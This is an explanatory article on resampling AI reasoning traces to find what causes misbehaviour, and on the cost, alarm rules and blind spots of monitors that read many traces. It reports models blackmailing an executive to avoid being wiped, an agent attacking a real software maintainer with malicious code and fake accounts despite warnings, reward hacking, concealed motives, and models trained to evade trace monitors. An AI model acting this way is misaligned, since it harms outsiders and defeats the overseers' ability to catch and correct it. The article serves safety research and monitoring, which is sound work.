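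The resampling method comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to mathematics problems and found that a few sentences, mostly ones where the model planned or backtracked, had an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning. Two of the same researchers led *Thought Branches* (Macar and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026), which applies resampling to harmful decisions.

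In the main scenario, adapted from work by Lynch and colleagues on "agentic misalignment", the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from company emails that the chief technology officer will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues ran four open reasoning models, two from Qwen and one each from NVIDIA and DeepSeek. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail, then sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. A judge sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and another model labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

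They define the importance of a sentence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference introduced earlier, between two distributions of outcomes:

importance of sentence i = KL(outcomes when the model writes something different at i ‖ outcomes when sentence i stays)

A replacement counts as different in meaning if the similarity between its embedding and the original's is below the median. In the coding example, which has only two outcomes, changing the rate of false reports from 31% to 1% gives an importance of about 0.32 nats.

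By this measure, all sentence types looked about equally important. One reason is that models repeat themselves. If a model would have written "I could use the affair" again two sentences later, deleting it once changes very little. Macar and colleagues therefore measured a sentence's resilience by removing it, resampling, removing the idea again wherever it came back, and counting the removals needed before it stopped reappearing. They then recalculated importance using only the continuations in which the idea never returned.

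Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four attempts. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which would move an outcome with a probability of 50% by 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that made a plan, such as emailing the executive and threatening to expose him, were harder to remove and mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival is more a rationalisation than a cause. A developer who read a few of these traces and trained the model to stop writing about its survival would probably not have changed the blackmail rate much.

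That doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because deleting the sentence leaves the threat of the wipe in the emails, and the model can still respond to it without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues call their finding a null result and note that a model's internal representations may differ from its text. To test the motive, an investigator could remove the planned wipe from the emails and measure the blackmail rate again.

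The revised measure probably also overstates the effect of planning. It keeps only continuations in which the plan never reappears, and a model that never mentions threatening the executive will seldom threaten him, so part of the effect follows almost by definition. The filter is less likely to explain the low score for self-preservation, because it was also applied to those sentences and the outcomes still hardly changed.

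### Replacements the model could have written

Earlier researchers often tested a trace by inserting a new sentence into it. If an investigator inserts "Wait, this would be wrong" and the model carries on with the blackmail, the sentence may have had no effect because it didn't fit the text around it. The result therefore doesn't show that the written reasoning has no influence.

Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences the model itself had produced. In the blackmail scenario and another about whistleblowing, they tried to discourage the behaviour by inserting doubts, ethical concerns, other options and similar thoughts. Some insertions were handwritten, and others came from other models' traces or from the same model in a different context. For the rest, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

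The borrowed and handwritten sentences barely changed how often the model carried out the behaviour. The resampled ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. The immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and shifted its plan after 64.7% of them, compared with 11.4% and 67.4% for the resampled ones. Handwritten edits often changed the next few lines, but the model tended to return to its original plan.

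A sampled sentence has exactly the same effect on the model as the same words typed by hand, because the model doesn't record where a sentence came from. But sampling finds words that fit the context and shows how likely the model was to write them, so the investigator can tell a thought that occurs in a tenth of runs from one that almost never occurs. If the model never expresses doubt in 1,000 attempts at that point, the investigator has no natural sentence to test and must write one by hand.

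### Influences that no sentence states

Sometimes no sentence marks the point where the reasoning turns. Macar and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test. They ran each question 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

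Macar and colleagues then cut each trace after every sentence, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 answers. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Across all the traces, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had been given a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly alters many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check.

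The rising curves are weaker evidence than they look, because any trace chosen for ending in a particular answer would show a rise, with or without a hint. A fair comparison would need traces that reached the same wrong answer without the hint. The missing "Waits" don't have this problem, because they come from comparing all the hinted traces with all the unhinted ones. A reader couldn't detect this difference from a single trace, since many honest traces don't contain a "Wait" either. If the same is true of deception, a monitor that searches each trace for a lie could miss a bias that is clear when a few hundred traces with the suspected influence are compared with those without it.

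### Grouping sentences from thousands of traces

Thousands of traces contain too many sentences to read, so researchers group sentences that mean roughly the same thing. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B's interview decisions, described earlier. The prompts paired the same résumés with names typical of Black or White, male or female candidates. The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters. A cluster's effect is the average change in the "yes" rate after one of its sentences appears.

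We learn almost nothing about a sentence from one continuation, but a cluster can contain many sentences whose effects we can average. If the samples are independent, the average effect for a cluster of 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 2 percentage points at most.

The clusters showed that remarks about a candidate being overqualified pushed the decision strongly towards "no". Mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often counted against the candidate too. Checking only which sentences appear with which answer would have been misleading. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

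Models almost never mention race or sex as a reason in this kind of task. But the sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to move the decision in the direction of the known bias, although the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate regression, the presence or absence of particular sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two groups. The regression doesn't use resampling, so it can't show that the sentences caused the difference.

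Anthropic grouped whole episodes in a similar way in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026). It used a classifier to find training episodes in which its model Claude Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it, which happened in about 2% to 3% of episodes. In 42% of these, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check, and in 13% it found a loophole. It argued that the situation wasn't real in only 0.5%, so looking at the most common bad reasoning in training would have given little warning that the model would later use this excuse when it broke into real systems.

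### Replaying a real incident

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises how AISI used repeated runs to investigate its July 2026 cybersecurity test, in which agents with internet access acted against real people. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

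In that run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". From the transcript alone, it was reasonable to think the model had made a factual mistake and would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real, but it was equally possible that it would have gone ahead. To find out, the investigators had to change what the model knew and run it again.

Long-running agents save space by periodically replacing their history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the accounts were older than the exercise, or that the attack would have consequences for real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from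 no clarifications to all 16, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

With about four clarifications about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. After the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That drop is far too large to be chance, although with so few runs, the true rate with the added section could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

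The 25 out of 25 result shows that the outcome was nearly certain by this point in the run, much as it was at the later cuts in the coding example. It doesn't measure the probability of an attack on this task, because every replay began with the attack already under way, whereas most of the original 43 runs contained no unsanctioned action.

The investigators also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument it gave for his being simulated. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. The investigators found no clearly invalid arguments that he was real, and they take this imbalance as a sign of motivated reasoning. That inference is shaky because he was real, and anyone arguing for the truth has less need of bad arguments.

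Their other evidence is better. As the attack went on, the model answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed what the tools had returned in those 25 runs and judged that the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only 1.

Replays showed the problem in other models too. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, didn't attack. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. The newer Anthropic models behave better, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of this is because they are safer and how much is because they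 more often recognise the scenario as an alignment test.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real companies because they believed the targets were simulated. It had drawn this explanation from transcripts of the incidents, and the explanation was wrong. After more thorough work, including resampling, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

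One of those transcripts was also less reassuring than it looked. An internal research model had broken into a third party's systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

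### When the intervention changes the result

One objection to these experiments is that editing a trace may itself change the model's behavior. In Anthropic's work on the internal research model, starting the model's next thought with a statement that the target was real raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 100%, and starting it with a statement that everything was simulated lowered the rate to zero. But a neutral opening also raised the rate, to 14%, so inserting text seems to have had some effect regardless of its content.

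The position of an edit also matters. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed the reminder. An investigator who tried only one position could have concluded that reminders work or that they mostly don't. The lower rate also suggests that a model tends to continue what it has been doing, so replays that start late in a bad run may overstate how readily it would misbehave from a fresh start.

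The choice of question and how it is presented can affect a model's answer. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, six models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the researchers asked whether a real person would be harmed, but only three did when asked whether the maintainer was real.

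When an investigator cuts a trace and resamples, the text before the cut stays exactly as the model wrote it. The model could have produced any of the continuations, and each is sampled with the probability it would really have had. The objection therefore doesn't affect the curve in the coding example, as long as the tools behave as they did in the original run. It applies to experiments that add or replace text, though sentences sampled from the model, which Macar and colleagues used, are less disruptive than handwritten ones.

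When an investigator has to write the text, as with the 16 clarifications, a neutral edit of the same length in the same place is a better baseline than the untouched trace. Measured against that baseline in the example above, stating that the target was real raises the rate from 14% to 100%, which is still a very large effect. Anthropic likewise places more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

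A control of this kind doesn't help if the model realises the whole situation is artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. In 89% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, Astra wrote in its traces that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the others. Astra's 32% attack rate could therefore be higher or lower than its rate in a real network.

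## Running a multi-sample monitor: cost, alarm rules and blind spots

An investigator can use thousands of runs to study one incident, but a monitor on live traffic has to determine for each request whether extra traces are worth drawing, while staying within a small share of the service's computing budget.

### What the extra traces cost

Take the cost of generating one trace as 1 unit, and suppose that a monitor can read it for 0.1. Reading every acting trace adds 10% to the cost of the service. If the developer draws 20 traces for every prompt, counting the acting trace as one of them, and reads them all, the total is 20 × 1.1 = 22 units, an increase of 2,100%. A cheaper, staged design reads every acting trace and draws the other 19 only when the monitor flags it. If c is the cost of reading a trace, k the number of traces and q the share of prompts that get the extra ones, then

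added cost = c + q · (k − 1) · (1 + c)

With 1% of prompts flagged, this comes to 0.1 + 0.01 × 19 × 1.1, or about 31%.

Nobody seems to have published the compute overhead of reading reasoning traces in particular, but Anthropic has measured it for a similar kind of monitor. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological and other weapons, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that adds about 1%. In the replacement, a probe screens all traffic by reading activations the model has already computed, and only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. The invented overhead of 10% lies between the two. Deception may be harder to screen for than weapons requests, so 1% is probably optimistic.

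| Design | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Read every acting trace at 0.1 | 10% |
| Draw and read 20 traces for every prompt | 2,100% |
| Read every acting trace, draw 19 more for the 1% flagged | 31% |
| Screen everything for 1%, then read and resample the 1% flagged | 22% |
| Screen everything for 1%, then read and resample the 0.1% flagged | 3% |

Once screening is cheap, nearly all the remaining cost is generation, so the developer saves more by resampling fewer prompts than by finding a cheaper reader. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-stage screening for attacks on websites, gives a rule for comparing the cost of the two stages. If the second stage examines a share b of harmless traffic, it costs more than the first once one examination costs more than 1/b first-stage checks. In the example, 19 extra traces cost as much as 209 first readings, so resampling costs more than first readings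 when the monitor flags more than about 0.5% of prompts.

A cheap first stage can also discard cases that a later stage would have caught. In one arrangement in *Escalate or Close*, rules forwarded the most unusual 20% of requests to a language model. This system escalated 73% of recent attacks, compared with 98% when the language model processed every request. It escalated only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of those requests a score of zero. A staged multi-sample monitor can likewise miss a prompt whose acting trace happens to look clean. Also drawing 20 traces for a random 0.1% of prompts would add about 2% to the cost and give the developer some idea of what the first stage misses.

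Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a staged monitor that checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. A fast filter answers with a single token and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A second pass over the same input, with written reasoning, lowers that to 0.4%. The second pass takes little extra computation because the server can reuse most of the work from the first. Neither pass draws another trace from the agent, but the figures show why careful reading should come before resampling. At the prices above, drawing 19 extra traces for 8.5% of prompts would add 178% to the cost, while drawing 19 for the 0.4% that remain after the second pass would add 8%.

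The second pass also let more dangerous actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second pass could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### Delay and side effects

Reading each run adds little delay if the monitor works from the model's internal states. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a detector of cheating in generated code, takes about 8 milliseconds per run and needs no extra tokens, while the probes it was compared with took 31 to 33 milliseconds and processed several hundred more tokens. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 99% of the cheating, compared with 91% to 93% for those probes.

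Generating new traces takes far longer. If the developer draws 19 at once after a flag, the user waits for the slowest, which will typically take longer than about 95% of the model's traces. Starting all 20 together avoids most of the wait but gives up the savings from staging. If the alarm rule requires two flags, the monitor can stop as soon as the second arrives. Actions that are easy to undo don't need to wait. For example, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because version control can reverse the edits.

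Agents pose a worse problem, because an agent that sends an email or deletes a branch would do so 20 times if it were run 20 times. A developer can avoid this by resampling only the next step. The model writes 19 more traces and proposed actions from the current point, and the software carries out none of them. In a run of 100 equal steps, this adds 19% to the cost if done once and 1,900% if done at every step. It also shows only what the agent would do next. To see where each path leads, the developer needs separate copies of the environment or simulated tools.

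The runs have to be isolated from each other. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, points out that runs stop being independent if they share something that earlier runs can change, such as a database. For example, if the first rerun switches off a log, the second finds it already off and may never show whether it would have switched it off too.

### Alarm rules for twenty traces

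A multi-sample monitor also needs a rule for how many flagged traces set off an alarm. The table assumes that the monitor flags 1% of harmless traces and never misses a harmful one, and that its verdicts are independent. The last two columns count only correct flags.

| Rule | False alarms on harmless prompts | Prompts caught if 1 in 10 samples is harmful | Prompts caught if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
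|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace flagged | 18% | 88% | 0.2% |
| At least two flagged | 1.7% | 61% | About 1 in 500,000 |
| At least three flagged | 0.1% | 32% | Almost none |

Across a whole service, even the "at least two" rule produces too many false alarms to be a reasonable compromise. Suppose users send a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 have a 10% chance of a harmful result and the rest have none. The "any" rule produces about 880 correct alarms and 182,000 false ones, while "at least two" produces about 610 and 16,800. At two minutes per alarm, review would take roughly 6,100 person-hours a day under the "any" rule and 580 under "at least two".

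Reading only the acting traces would catch all of the roughly 100 harmful results that reached users, with about 10,000 false alarms. The rules for 20 traces find many more dangerous prompts, but on nine out of ten of those prompts the user received a harmless result. The extra traces therefore add little in live use if the monitor can already recognise harm in the acting trace. They are useful to a tester working before release, who wants the list of dangerous prompts. Nobody is waiting for an answer at that stage, and a false alarm only takes time to review.

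Twenty traces are too few to catch very rare harm, in either testing or live monitoring. If 1 in 10,000 traces is harmful, a sample of twenty will contain no harmful trace 99.8% of the time. A tester needs far more samples or one of the estimation methods described earlier, while a live monitor has to catch the harmful trace when it occurs.

This also rules out reducing false alarms by ignoring a flag on the acting trace unless one of the 19 extra traces is flagged too. On a prompt where 1 sample in 10 is harmful, this rule would keep about 86% of the correct flags, leaving aside false positives among the extra traces, but it would discard 99.8% of them if only 1 in 10,000 were harmful. A second, more careful reading of the same trace, as in auto mode, doesn't depend on how often the prompt produces harmful traces.

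The independence assumption also matters, because some harmless prompts, such as a request to explain a known cyberattack, may produce suspicious-looking traces every time. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 20% of the traces on one harmless prompt in 20 and none on the others, so that the average is still 1%. The "any" rule then gives a false alarm on 4.9% of harmless prompts, and the "at least two" rule on 4.7%. Requiring a second flag barely helps because the false flags are concentrated on a few prompts. A developer can check for this pattern by drawing 20 traces on each of a few hundred harmless prompts and looking at how the flags are distributed.

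False alarms also accumulate over a long agent run. At auto mode's rate of 0.4% per checked action, a session with 300 checked actions has a 70% chance of at least one wrongful block. After a block, Anthropic's software returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer way. It stops the agent and prompts a person only after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total. If wrongful blocks were independent, three in a row would occur in about 1 in 50,000 such sessions. They probably aren't, since a classifier that is wrong about what the user permitted is likely to repeat the mistake.

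Asking a person to approve every action is a poor alternative. Before auto mode, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the number of requests increased. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

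### Measured results from comparing several traces

Published measurements of monitors that read many traces are scarce, and none of those discussed here comes from a live service that resamples its users' prompts. The closest is a benchmark on which monitors read several agent runs side by side. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested six language models on 517 runs, 268 of which contained a reward hack, meaning a trick that earns a good score without doing the task properly. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read each run alone and 63% when it read runs in groups. (The score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so it doesn't mean that the monitor found 63% of the hacks.)

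Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, gaining 34 points when it read runs in groups of ten. When it read runs one at a time, it never flagged a harmless run but missed most of the hacks. Most of the improvement in naming the right kind of hack came from going from one run to five, and going to ten added little. The monitors also did better when 90% of a group was harmless than when 25% was, which is encouraging for detecting rare failures, where one bad run would be among many good ones.

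Each group combined runs from separate tasks, though, rather than reruns of one prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the runs to order, and engineers had checked them. Twenty attempts at the same task might be easier to compare, because any difference would stand out, or harder, because a model that cheats every time would give the monitor no honest attempt to compare with the others. Length also limits the method. Deshpande and colleagues stopped at ten runs because several of the monitors could take in only 200,000 tokens.

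A simpler multi-sample monitor ignores what the traces contain and looks for disagreement between runs. Mehta ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 research questions, and used the variation between runs to predict which answers were wrong. Given a wrong answer and a correct one, this method rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong 62–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy on three of the models from 74–82% to 87–88%, but left roughly 40–45% of the questions unanswered. Three runs cost $0.03 to $0.15 per question, three times as much as one.

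Comparing samples can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In Mehta's tests, such mistakes made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's, so the more consistent model had a larger share of errors that this method would miss. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were given several variants of financial questions, 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across the variants. Filtering by consistency still cut the error rate by about a third, but most of the wrong answers passed as reliable.

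The older paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* sets the same limit on its own method, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The method detects statements that a model makes up because it lacks knowledge. The paper excludes cases in which training has led a model to mislead users systematically, because the answers may then agree perfectly. A developer looking for deception therefore needs a monitor that examines the traces' content as well as whether they differ.

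### When extra traces correct a misreading

Extra traces can make up for a monitor's poor recall if its misses vary from run to run. Suppose an agent misbehaves every time on a certain prompt but states its plan clearly in only 30% of its traces. A monitor that recognises only clear statements has a 70% chance of missing the plan in the trace that leads to the action, but less than a 0.1% chance of missing it in all of 20 sampled traces. If the agent instead states its plan clearly in every trace on 30% of prompts and in no trace on the rest, monitoring 20 traces catches no more than monitoring one.

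*Terminal Wrench* (2026) suggests how much a monitor can lose when the reasoning is vague. GPT-5.4 read runs in which agents had cheated on terminal tasks. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 82% of them. It caught 62% after the researchers removed explicit mentions of cheating from the reasoning, and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. If the acting trace resembles the rewritten version and other traces from the same prompt resemble the original, resampling could recover much of the difference. The threshold would have to be stricter, though, because at a 5% false-positive rate per trace, the "any" rule gives a false alarm on 64% of harmless prompts.

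Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) give examples of both kinds of miss in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. In one experiment, they trained a small coding model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its traces. The model cheated often, but the monitor flagged only 1.4% of its dishonest solutions, compared with 2.9% of its honest ones. Taking more samples would make this monitor misleading. Over 20 independent traces, the "any" rule would raise an alarm on 25% of prompts where the model always cheats and on 44% of those where it never does.

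The researchers then retrained the model to make its traces more informative. For each prompt x, the method samples several traces z with their outputs o and rewards each trace according to

reward for trace i = [ln P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln(average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))] / length of oᵢ

A trace earns a high reward when it predicts its own output much better than the other traces do. If all the traces predict the output equally well, the reward is zero. The training concentrates on the least informative traces and penalises changes to which outputs follow a given trace, so that the model can't easily invent a private code. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular one.

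Afterwards, the monitor flagged 37.4% of the dishonest solutions and 3.9% of the honest ones. It is still weak on a single trace but could be strong across twenty. If the verdicts are independent, an alarm set to go off at four or more flags out of twenty would catch 97% of prompts on which the model always cheats and give a false alarm on 0.7% of those on which it never does. Anwar and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and its accuracy would depend on how much more often the monitor flags harmful traces than harmless ones.

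Another experiment measured both average results and the worst of four runs. A customer-support model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects and to hide its reasons from a monitor. It denied a defect in 55.6% of runs, and in 91.6% of scenarios it did so in at least one of four runs. After retraining, these figures fell to 24.5% and 43.0%. The monitor's recall on deceptive runs rose from 39.5% to 93.1% on average and from 21.4% to 84.9% in the worst case.

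If the worst-case figure is the share of scenarios in which the monitor caught every deceptive run, independent misses would put it at about 16% before the retraining and 85% after, close to what the researchers measured. The misses on this model therefore look mostly like variation between runs, so extra traces would probably have helped even before the retraining.

The same training may also ease the tradeoff between compute and readability. Developers can reduce the compute needed for sampling by training models to write shorter traces, but these leave things out. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces and scored them from 0 to 4 on Emmons and colleagues' measure. On difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Retraining recovered 56% of that drop, and 61% of the drop in the worst of four traces, while keeping 80% of the reduction in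 tokens.

Researchers deliberately gave these models their flaws, and Anwar and colleagues say no one has yet shown that the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. The retraining also changed the models' behaviour, as the fall in denials shows, so it did more than make existing behaviour more visible.

### When every trace hides the same thing

A reason may affect a model's answers without being acknowledged in any sample. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by inserting reasons into the traces of three open models. In one example, they requested a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and began the trace with a decision to leave out Einstein, justified either by hatred of humans or by something milder, such as pseudoscientists' misuse of his name. Over 50 such requests with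 100 samples each, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists without the insertion. The insertion lowered that rate by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the name out. Few replies gave the real reason, especially when it was ugly.

| Model | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|
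| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

In the other replies, the model often invented an explanation, such as wanting to cover a wider range of fields. A monitor that questions the model afterward, or reads only its answers, could collect 20 of these explanations and find that they broadly agree.

Repeated questioning can sometimes help. For Qwen3-235B and the plausible reasons, even the request that drew out the real reason least often did so in 16% of replies, so 20 replies would include it about 97% of the time. The monitor would still have to work out which of the 20 explanations was true. On some requests with extreme reasons, each model gave the real reason in none of its 100 replies, so asking 20 times would almost certainly not help.

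In the study, the injected reason appeared in the trace, where a monitor could have read it, but the models concealed it in their later explanations. This is a reason to monitor the trace a model produces while acting rather than rely on its later account of its behaviour. The study doesn't measure how often models leave a real motive out of their traces.

Some evidence suggests that models aren't yet good at doing that deliberately. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on an OpenAI study in which reasoning models almost always failed to steer what their traces contained. But the later AISI tests described above found newer models improving at it, so a developer who relies on this weakness should measure it again for each new model.

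Extra traces can be misleading if the model recognises a test, even if it hides nothing. An agent may act badly on a real server, then behave well in 19 reruns because it notices that the tools are simulated. The clean reruns would make the trace it acted on look like a fluke. Searching the extra traces for remarks about being tested helps only if the model writes down its suspicion. Resampling the next step from the real history, without carrying out the action, gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

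### When every judgement has the same flaw

A blind spot in the monitor can affect all 20 traces, because the same monitor judges them all. Deshpande and colleagues found that monitors often excused a reward hack because the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it was doing. A monitor with that tendency will excuse every trace in which the agent is equally open.

Lie detectors that read activations can fail in the same way. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes one that separated truthful answers almost perfectly from lies that a model had been instructed to tell. It flagged 9% of the lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told without instructions, and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. If each verdict were independent, the detector would flag at least one of 20 lies from the larger model a third of the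 time. It probably misses these lies because they are subtler than those it learned from, in which case it would miss most of the 20 for the same reason.

Adding different monitors helps less than it seems it should. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that were judging whether one sentence follows from another. The formula gives 2.2 judges, and at that correlation no number of additional models could raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

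Stronger judges make fewer errors, but the errors they make are more likely to be shared. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading models raised that figure from 1.9 to 3.8, but the original three still had the highest accuracy by majority vote.

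Neither study involved monitors reading traces for deception, so the correlations may differ for such monitors. The benchmark of reward hacks suggests they are high. Its three best monitors agreed with one another on 91% of runs, and a single monitor reached the same verdict on 90% of runs when it read them again. A second model from another company therefore provided little more of an independent check than a second reading by the first model.

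Evidence from outside the trace is more likely to expose a shared flaw. Anwar and colleagues caught their coding model cheating by running its code on tests it had never seen, while the trace monitor missed nearly all of the cheating. Auto mode's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not its reasoning, so that the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous step is safe. Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic describes the classifier as a complement to reading traces, because an agent that disguises its reasoning may still take an action that breaks a rule, and one whose actions look harmless may reveal its intention in the trace.
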